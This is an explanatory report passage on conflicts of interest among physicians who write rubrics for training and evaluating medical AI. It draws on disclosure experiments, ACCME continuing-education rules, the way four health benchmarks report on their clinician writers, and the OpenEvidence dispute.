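The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes it in full. The 147 participants, all students, guessed the value of six jars of coins. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

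In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only one of those two groups had this conflict disclosed on the estimator's sheet.

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
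| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates when their conflict was undisclosed, and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the estimator to discount their advice, and that they may feel less guilty because the estimator has been warned. Estimators who knew of the conflict moved further from the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

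The full results are more complicated than this summary. The coins were worth $18.16 on average and people tended to guess low, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth, which is probably why an undisclosed conflict did not measurably harm estimators. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered and so further off. The increase in error was statistically significant, while the loss in estimators' earnings narrowly missed significance. When Cain measured errors against what advisers without a conflict privately believed, they rose from $3.41 with no conflict to $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

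A second experiment in the dissertation corrected some of these weaknesses. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses near the campus, with the same adviser throughout. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed their incentives. Those with a conflict suggested $236,137 when they didn't disclose it and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. Estimators discounted advice that came with a disclosure, which generally made their answers more accurate. But *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) explains that disclosure backfires when people don't discount the advice enough to offset disclosure's effect on the adviser.

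Later studies differ on how general the problem is. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find disclosure helpful, particularly with feedback, sanctions or professional norms. They argue that these results often don't carry over to medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a physician who favours Brand X probably believes in it.

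Rubric writers differ from the students in ways that make exaggeration less likely. No drug company pays them by the point, and they have professional norms to follow and a licence to protect. But competition for clients won't restrain them, since chatbot users don't choose the rubric writers or even know they exist.

The estimators could discount a suggestion after a warning, but a rubric's formula counts the Brand X line's seven points whatever the writer has declared. Publishing her speaking fees could leave her feeling freer to favour the drug without giving the model any reason to discount her opinion. Disclosure helps here only if it reaches someone who can change the rubric or give the question to another physician.

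That person may not be able to correct the points reliably either. Cain also describes a small study with Moore in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population. Before answering, they saw a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Their answers shifted towards that figure, and telling them that its author wanted to mislead them made no significant difference. A reviewer who sees "Brand X: 7 points" next to a note about speaking fees might likewise adjust only slightly, to six. She would do better to set the points herself before seeing the first physician's number.

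### What medical education requires

US physicians take courses to maintain their licences and certificates, and the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) accredits organisations that offer them. Its conflict rules are in some ways stricter than those for guideline panels, and they cover people whose work looks a lot like rubric writing.

ACCME's *Standard 3* requires the accredited organisation to collect information about all financial relationships people have had in the previous 24 months with "ineligible companies", such as drug and device makers. There is no minimum amount, and people must list a relationship even if they consider it irrelevant. Shares in individual companies count, but diversified funds do not. The organisation then decides which relationships are relevant and takes steps to prevent bias before the person starts work. Before the course begins,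 it must tell learners the person's name, the company and the kind of relationship, but it doesn't have to give the amount.

These rules avoid several problems that auditors found in guideline disclosures. Nobody can leave out a payment because they consider it too small or not "pertinent". The rule on shares also covers stock bought on the open market, which Open Payments doesn't record.

ACCME's rules apply to everyone who can affect the content, including reviewers, editors and staff. Employees and owners of ineligible companies can't control content, with a few exceptions, such as when the subject is unrelated to the company's products. ACCME requires steps to prevent bias before the presentation, so checking for it during the presentation isn't enough. The equivalent for rubrics would be to decide who may write about diabetes drugs before drafting begins, rather than rely on a reviewer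 to notice the seven points.

Naming people with financial ties is easier in education than in rubric writing. A course has a title, a few speakers and an audience that can read a disclosure slide before the first talk. A model may learn from thousands of rubrics, and a user would learn little about a particular answer from a list of their writers. The first steps, collecting every tie and having someone else judge which ones are relevant, would work almost unchanged for rubric writers.

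### Education credits in ChatGPT for Clinicians

One product now combines the two fields. OpenAI offers a free service for verified US clinicians, and its help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, says that users can earn continuing education credits "on eligible clinical questions". According to TechTarget, eligible evidence reviews count towards the credits automatically.

OpenAI's help page does not name an accredited organisation, the type of credit or anyone's financial relationships. OpenAI may give these details inside the product or on the certificate, so their absence from the help page doesn't show that OpenAI has broken a rule. But most such credits require certification by an accredited organisation. The American Medical Association's *How to decipher CME requirements* explains that only organisations accredited by ACCME, or by a state medical society that ACCME recognises, can certify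 AMA Category 1 credit, which many licensing and specialty boards accept.

Similar services are more explicit about accreditation. Healio (2026) names its sister company Vindico Medical Education as the accredited provider of credits for searches in Healio AI. NYU Langone Health's *CME Credit Now Available with UpToDate Expert AI* includes the product's accreditation statement and says each search earns half a credit.

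Naming a provider still wouldn't reveal the financial ties of everyone who influenced an answer. ACCME's *Internet Searching and Learning Activities* (2024) describes this kind of credit as self-directed learning from a database that an accredited provider has vetted. For one such activity, the Medical College of Wisconsin states that the planners have no relevant financial relationships and that it chose the databases for their independence, but it doesn't list the ties of the people who wrote the databases' material.

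ACCME treats courses based on journal articles in much the same way. The course provider need not collect the authors' financial relationships, because the journal already has a process for that, but it must still collect them from whoever chose the article. Extending this exemption to a language model would make sense only if the developer had a comparable process for the physicians who shaped the model.

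ACCME tightened its expectations for AI in 2026. *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires that people without relevant financial relationships make all decisions about using AI in accredited education. When learners ask a system clinical questions directly, experienced clinicians identified by the provider must oversee the system and its underlying processes. ACCME's *Urgent Alert on the Use of AI in Accredited CE* (April 2026) makes the accredited provider solely responsible for the information learners get from the AI, and the provider can't pass that responsibility to a vendor. The provider must also test the system's answers against defined clinical scenarios before using it.

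Neither text mentions physicians who write training rubrics. ACCME defines control as the opportunity to affect content, which could literally include them. But its examples are people who work on a particular course, so a physician who finished her rubrics a year before the credits existed probably falls outside the definition. A physician who writes test scenarios for the accredited provider is more clearly covered. If the same physician did both jobs, she might write the same line about Brand X in each, but ACCME's rules would require her to declare her speaking fees only when writing the test scenarios.

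### Three options for the Brand X criterion

A developer could adopt these rules in several ways. None of the studies above tested these options on rubric writers, so the comparison below is original analysis. It uses the rubric from the worked example, in which a physician who receives speaking fees from the maker of Brand X gives the brand seven points and leaves out cheaper tablets.

| Option | What it would catch | Main cost | What it would miss |
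|---|---|---|---|
| Private declaration, with recusal by topic | Declared ties, before drafting begins | Collecting and checking forms, reassigning questions | Undeclared ties, and the developer's own |
| Published group totals | Topics where many writers have ties | Compiling figures without identifying anyone | Which criteria those writers affected |
| Named public disclosure | False or incomplete declarations, if outsiders check them | Privacy and recruitment | Any criterion that nobody goes back to change |

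With private declaration, the physician lists her speaking fees when she signs up. The question from the 58-year-old is labeled "diabetes drugs", so the software sends it to a colleague without a relevant tie. If he gives Brand X four points, the better answer ranks first again, and he may also remember the cheaper tablets. Of the three options, only this one changes the rubric before a model trains on it.

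The paperwork would be cheap. If each of 260 physicians spent half an hour on it, at the $130 an hour that Mercor advertised, it would cost $16,900. If 500 of 5,000 questions involved a choice of product and a quarter of those were first assigned to a physician with a relevant tie, staff would have to reassign 125 questions. The developer would also have to pay for checking the forms against Open Payments, because guideline authors often leave payments out of their disclosures. For physicians in most other countries, it would have to rely largely on what they disclosed. The rules also wouldn't address personal preference, since a physician with no ties may still give Brand X seven points because they like it.

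With private declaration, outsiders also have to trust the developer. Published totals for each topic would give them something to check and show researchers which rubrics to examine first. For instance, a developer could report that six of the eight physicians who set points on diabetes drugs had received money from a company that makes one. A single total for the whole project would be much less useful, because a report that 30 percent of all writers have industry ties could hide that concentration. But if only two physicians wrote about weekly injections, a total for that topic would nearly identify them. The developer would have to merge small topics, where one physician's preference has the most influence.

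Named disclosure would let anyone compare the physician's declaration with the payments register. If the developer also published who wrote each criterion, a reader could trace the seven points to a speaker for Brand X. Knowing this, some physicians might turn down promotional work or declare it accurately. But the seven points would stay in the rubric until someone objected and the developer acted, and by then a model might already have been trained on it. Physicians who value their privacy might also leave, including some with no financial ties.

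A developer could combine the first two options for little more than the cost of the first, since it would already have the declarations. It could also hire an outside auditor to confirm, under a confidentiality agreement, that the totals match the forms and that recused physicians did not work on the relevant questions. This would provide much of the checking that named disclosure offers, without publishing a list of contractors. For the audit to be possible, the developer would have to record who writes each criterion from the first draft onwards.

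## What AI developers disclose about rubric writers, and why conflict rules are missing

All four health evaluations compared here report how many clinicians worked on them, and most give some information about the clinicians' specialties. None reports the clinicians' industry payments. Only one describes a conflict-of-interest rule for the people who wrote its criteria, and hospitals and universities in China built that evaluation, rather than an AI company.

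### What four evaluations report

OpenAI's June 2026 page on health in ChatGPT describes the company's network of physicians. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians wrote the rubrics for an AI tool that turns recorded consultations into notes. The tool is part of the medical records software made by Canvas Medical, a much smaller developer than OpenAI. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Stanford test of whether AI agents can do a physician's work inside a medical records system. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* presents the fourth evaluation, Med Evidence Bench.

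| | OpenAI | Canvas Medical | PhysicianBench | Med Evidence Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | More than 260 | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| Specialties | 26 | Given for the cases, not the writers | Listed for each person | 10 |
| Location | 60 countries | Not reported for the group | Recruited through Stanford | Seven hospitals in China |
| Experience | Not reported | Not reported | 5 to 12 years | Not reported |
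| Names | Not reported | In the acknowledgements | Codes only | Not reported |
| Pay | Not reported | Costed at $100 an hour | Not reported | Not reported |
| Funder | Not stated (OpenAI's own network) | Canvas Medical | One author's scholarship | Not reported |
| Industry payments | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Recusal | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | From final adjudication only |

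"Not reported" doesn't show whether any rubric writer had a conflict or whether the team asked, because a team may collect declarations without publishing them. The OpenAI column covers only one product page, and the company may report more elsewhere. The table includes only one large AI developer and no contractor such as Mercor, so it can't establish what is usual in the industry.

Canvas Medical is the most open of the four about names and money. Shah and colleagues thank the clinicians by name, state that the company funded their work, and value their 919 hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $91,900. The clinicians' actual pay may have differed. At least one developer, then, was able to publish the names of its rubric writers, although the paper doesn't report whether anyone turned down the work because they would be named.

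Drug company payments also matter less for Canvas's rubrics than for most. The rubrics score how faithfully a note records a consultation. The note should name whichever drug the doctor prescribed, so a clinician writing a rubric has little room to favour a drug maker they have ties to.

Canvas's method could accept biased rubrics if a developer used it for treatment advice. Each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes, then wrote a rubric. The grader scored both notes three times, and Canvas accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. This is a strict test of whether the rubric reflects its author's judgment, but it doesn't check whether that judgment is biased. A physician who preferred the answer naming Brand X would write a rubric that put that answer first, and the rubric would pass.

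PhysicianBench describes its clinicians' backgrounds in the most detail. Liu and colleagues list a department and years of experience for each of the 11 reviewers. Eight work in internal medicine, and the other three work in cardiology, emergency medicine and psychiatry. The benchmark's 100 tasks cover 21 subspecialties, with ten tasks each in endocrinology and haematology.

Each task comes from a real case in which a primary care doctor asked a subspecialist for advice. A language model helped draft the task and its checkpoints from that material, and the 11 reviewers then checked that the result was sound and matched the subspecialist's answer. If an endocrinologist with industry ties had recommended a particular drug in the original consultation, that preference could have carried over into a checkpoint. Full disclosure by all 11 reviewers wouldn't reveal those ties, because the endocrinologist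 isn't one of them.

A single checkpoint also affects the score more in PhysicianBench than a criterion does in HealthBench. Tasks average 6.7 checkpoints, and an agent gets credit for a task only if it passes all of them. Twenty-six of the tasks concern prescribing. For some checkpoints, software searches the records system for an order that matches an expected drug name and dose. If the expected name were a brand when several drugs were suitable, an agent that chose another suitable drug would fail the whole task. The examples Liu and colleagues give are broader. One checkpoint accepts any high-intensity statin in the right dose range.

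### The conflict rule in Med Evidence Bench

Med Evidence Bench shows that a team can ask rubric writers about conflicts. Fourteen clinicians from seven large Chinese hospitals worked on it. Two advisers set the scope and the principles for writing criteria, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three people verified the evidence, and two independent reviewers settled disputes.

All the physicians who wrote, reviewed or adjudicated criteria declared potential conflicts concerning the evaluated models, related products and organisations that develop guidelines. A physician with a direct conflict took no part in the final adjudication of the criterion concerned.

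Asking about models matters because two of the ten systems tested, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, are medical products, and they came first and second overall. A physician who advised one of those companies could have written criteria that its answers tended to meet. The team also limited this risk by fixing the criteria and their points on 1 May 2026, before it tested any model. Several of the models, including Baichuan-M4, came out after that date, so nobody could have written criteria to fit their answers.

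Ties to guideline organisations matter because of how the benchmark awards points. For the scenarios based on laboratory reports, 734 of the 2,992 criteria require an answer to state the relevant rule and name a source for it, most often a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. A physician who had helped to write one of those documents could gain some prestige if models had to cite it. (The models earned only 16.5 percent of these points on average, partly because the prompts didn't ask for sources.)

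It is unclear whether "related products" means only products related to the models, such as a chatbot built on one of them, or also includes drugs, devices and laboratory tests. Under the broader meaning, a physician would have had to declare a speaking fee from the maker of Brand X. The difference is important for this benchmark because 254 of its 1,536 items are about assessing medication, and they contain 824 of the 6,411 criteria, or about 13 percent. Makers of laboratory tests could also have an interest, because some criteria reward recommending further tests.

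The recusal rule also applied too late to stop a physician with a conflict from writing a criterion or setting its points. It required her to stay out of the final adjudication. The two independent reviewers adjudicated *disputed* criteria, so on a literal reading, a criterion that nobody disputed, as could easily be the case with the Brand X line, might never have reached that stage.

If the seven specialists shared the work evenly, each wrote about 916 criteria, roughly five times the HealthBench average. One specialist's undeclared financial tie could therefore affect many criteria on a topic.

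Penalties deserve particular attention, because they can erase everything else an answer earned. The overall score is:

score = (points earned on items with no safety error) ÷ (all available points)

Suppose a physician with ties to Brand X lists "suggests an older tablet without warning about low blood sugar" as a safety error. An answer that earns 23 of 30 points but omits the warning would then score zero for the whole item, whereas an 8-point penalty under HealthBench's formula would leave it with 15 of 30. The warning may be medically appropriate for some of the older tablets, so a reviewer would find it hard to object. She would have to check whether the rubric treats the injection's side effects just as severely.

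Other rules in the benchmark partly protect against a slanted criterion. The team required the wording to match the strength of the evidence, so a physician couldn't turn "should be considered" into a firm recommendation without support from the source. It also barred the same medical claim from earning points twice within an item, which would prevent a writer from rewarding Brand X once under treatment and again under follow-up. The evidence check covered whether a source applied to the patient in the case, and the team didn't accept a citation alone as proof.

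It is unknown how well the conflict rule worked, because the paper doesn't report how many physicians declared a conflict, what counted as a direct one, how often anyone stepped aside, or whether anybody checked the declarations. It states that its authors have no competing interests, but this doesn't summarize what the 14 clinicians declared. Readers therefore can't tell whether the rule was ever used or which topics any declared conflicts involved.

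A developer that wanted to copy the rule could fix its main weaknesses fairly easily by naming makers of drugs, devices and tests in the question and applying the recusal before drafting begins. It could also publish the number of declarations in one more sentence.

### Checklists for medical benchmarks

A developer may follow a quality checklist without ever having to consider financial conflicts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedCheck, a checklist of 46 questions about medical benchmarks. The topics include whether qualified medical experts took part in development, whether experts reviewed the data, bias in the model's answers, and whether the developers openly discuss limitations, but no question covers the experts' financial interests.

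Conflict rules may be missing partly because many benchmarks have more basic problems. When Chen, Yu and their team applied MedCheck to 56 benchmarks, 31 had no clear data audit or expert review. For those, asking whether the reviewers had conflicts would be premature. The team based its scores on public papers, code and websites, so some benchmarks may have had reviews that their developers never described.

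The team also found that 45 of the 56 benchmarks had no clear maintenance plan and 35 had no public channel for feedback. A reader who learns from a disclosure that a rubric writer has a conflict may therefore have nowhere to report it, and nobody may be responsible for correcting the rubric.

Checklists for reporting studies could also include a question about rubric writers' financial interests. Med Evidence Bench follows two such checklists, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN, which cover studies of language models and generative AI in health. It remains to be checked whether either of these, or CHART, a similar guideline for studies of health chatbots, includes an item on the interests of people who write or apply criteria. Med Evidence Bench's declarations may have come from such an item or from the team's own initiative. Either way, a reporting checklist affects only work that is written up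 as a study, and a developer's private training rubrics may never be part of one.

### The dispute over OpenEvidence

A public argument about conflicts of interest in medical AI evaluation broke out in 2026, but it concerned researchers who had run a study, not rubric writers. OpenEvidence makes a widely used AI tool that answers physicians' questions from the medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared this tool and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models on 1,000 items from HealthBench and an exam-based test. The general models did better, and GPT-5 scored highest.

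*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) reports that the revised version used newer general models and 500 benchmark questions, with three AI models as judges. After criticism from peer reviewers, the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians. Three physicians from a blinded panel of 12 assessed each answer to those questions, and the general models again did better.

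OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". The company said that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing medical AI tool of their own, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests in line with institutional and journal policies. He declined to comment further.

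Spichak gives no date for the request, so a reader can't tell whether it came before the researchers began the study. It is also unclear whether the tool would have earned them money. A plan to build a competing product could be a serious conflict, but a hospital that wants software for its own staff has a weaker financial interest than a company that wants to sell it.

The complaints about method are a separate issue, because they would apply equally to researchers with no stake in the outcome. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first version wrote that the design had "fundamental flaws" but accepted that the main observation might be "directionally correct". Another concern was that the general models might have seen the test questions during training.

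The argument didn't cover the rubric writers, at least in Spichak's account. Part of the evidence came from HealthBench, so physicians' criteria helped determine which product won. OpenAI owns the benchmark and makes one of the competing models. That doesn't show that HealthBench favours OpenAI, and the physicians' panel reached a similar result on different questions. But to know everyone's interests in such a comparison, a reader would have to ask about the benchmark's owner and its rubric writers as well as the study's authors.

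A later preprint with a similar design found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models. According to Spichak, its disclosure statement says that none of the authors belonged to the company, but that OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who graded the answers. The researchers disclosed this developer fee for the physicians as a group, without having to name anyone.

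The graders didn't know which tool had produced each answer, which should limit the fee's influence. Canvas Medical also hid the source of each note from its clinicians when they compared notes from OpenAI and Anthropic models. A similar safeguard isn't possible for the Brand X criterion, because a physician has to know which drug she is writing about.

### Possible reasons for the missing rules

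No developer appears to have explained why it lacks conflict rules, so the reasons below are inferences. Some developers may also have rules they don't publish.

The simplest explanation for the missing conflict rules is that nobody requires them. Open Payments requires drug and device makers to report, and the accreditation rules for medical education probably don't reach a physician who writes training rubrics. Journals ask authors to declare their interests, but most rubric writers are not authors. In Canvas's study, 20 clinicians evaluated notes and wrote rubrics. The paper's statement on competing interests covers the five who were also authors, but apparently not the other 15.

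This probably explains much of it, since medical societies also tightened their rules under outside pressure from groups such as the Institute of Medicine. But it explains only why developers can go without rules. Med Evidence Bench had a rule, even though its team could have followed common practice and not asked about conflicts.

Developers may also regard rubric writers as contractors who supply a service, much like the people who label photographs. Recruiters' advertisements, which list hourly rates and minimum terms, fit this view. However, it is a weak justification for having no conflict rules, since the rules for medical education cover even editors and staff. A physician who decides that Brand X earns seven points has at least as much influence as an editor who checks course slides.

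People who build AI evaluations may think first of conflicts involving AI models. Shah and colleagues declare no financial relationships with the companies behind the language models, beyond ordinary service agreements. Med Evidence Bench asked its physicians about the evaluated models, and OpenEvidence's complaint was about a competing AI product. In all three cases the concern is that someone might favour one model over another, which is reasonable when the purpose is to rank models. But when rubrics are also used to train a model to give advice, favouring one drug over another matters too, and a declaration about AI companies won't reveal it.

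Some developers may believe that good evidence makes the physicians' interests unimportant. In a July press release, OpenEvidence (2026) argued that a medical answer deserves trust because of the strength of its evidence, not the number of reviewers a company has retained to approve it. The company was promoting its own evidence-grading feature and wasn't discussing rubric writers, but the argument would extend to them. It has some force, because readers can check a citation but not a reviewer's state of mind. However, evidence alone doesn't determine how many points a criterion should be worth.

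A developer that recruits through an intermediary may not know who its writers are, though Canvas could name the clinicians it found through XPC, a primary care community. A large contractor with thousands of experts might be less willing to share names, because they are valuable to its competitors. The contractor could instead collect the conflict-of-interest declarations itself and tell the developer only, for example, that writer 112 shouldn't receive questions about diabetes drugs.

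Many countries have no payment register, which makes declarations hard to check, especially for a network like OpenAI's. That is a poor reason not to ask for them, because even an unchecked form would reveal some ties. The Med Evidence Bench team collected declarations from physicians in China, whom Open Payments doesn't cover.

Speed and scale are stronger arguments against elaborate conflict rules than against a simple disclosure form. Canvas's clinicians spent 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, so a new declaration for every rubric would slow them down considerably. A single half-hour form for each of the 20 clinicians would have taken ten hours, about 1 percent of the 919 hours they spent.

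Cost could also make the question less pressing over time. Shah and colleagues estimate that a model-written rubric costs $0.02, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. In their last three experiments, model-written rubrics agreed with a clinician's rubric on how to rank notes about as well as a second clinician's rubric did. A developer that expects models to write most rubrics may see little point in a disclosure system for physicians. But Shah and colleagues still want clinicians' rubrics to be the standard for checking model-written ones. Fewer physicians would then each have more influence, which would make their financial ties more important.

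The main reason conflict rules are missing may be a belief that review by several physicians is enough. Such review can be demanding. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) created 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable answers. One physician could approve, edit or reject a draft case, and a second then judged it without seeing the first one's verdict. The physicians rejected 60 of 110 drafts and edited almost half of those they kept.

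Careful reviewers still disagree about matters of judgment. When eight other physicians labelled which ethical values each option promoted or violated, pairs of them agreed 59 percent of the time. Most disagreements were mild, with one physician seeing a value at stake where the other saw none. Canvas's clinicians also differed. Two of them independently wrote a rubric for each case, and in the first four experiments their rubrics put a given pair of notes in the same order roughly three-quarters of the time. This fell to about 70 percent in the last three, partly because the notes had become so good that there was less to separate them. (These shares are calculated from the reported rank correlations and ignore ties.)

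Where physicians are divided, one reviewer with a conflict can change the outcome. Suppose three physicians vote on whether a rubric should prefer Brand X, and one of them always votes for it because of her ties to the maker. The table gives the chance that Brand X wins, assuming that the others vote independently:

| Share of other physicians who prefer Brand X | No reviewer with a conflict | One of three with a conflict |
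|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

If most physicians think Brand X is a poor choice, the other panelists will usually outvote a colleague who has ties to it. If physicians are evenly split, her vote on a panel of three raises Brand X's chance of winning a majority from 50 to 75 percent. On a panel of seven, that chance would be 66 percent, but only if none of the other six shares her ties.

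Questions that divide physicians evenly are common enough to matter. Chandak and colleagues gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, and in 24 of the cases neither answer won more than 70 percent of the votes. They chose difficult cases, so the share in ordinary practice is surely lower. The language models they tested showed little of this division, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. If training on a rubric taught a model to prefer Brand X, it might recommend Brand X to nearly everyone who asked, even though physicians were evenly divided and one reviewer's vote had decided the question.
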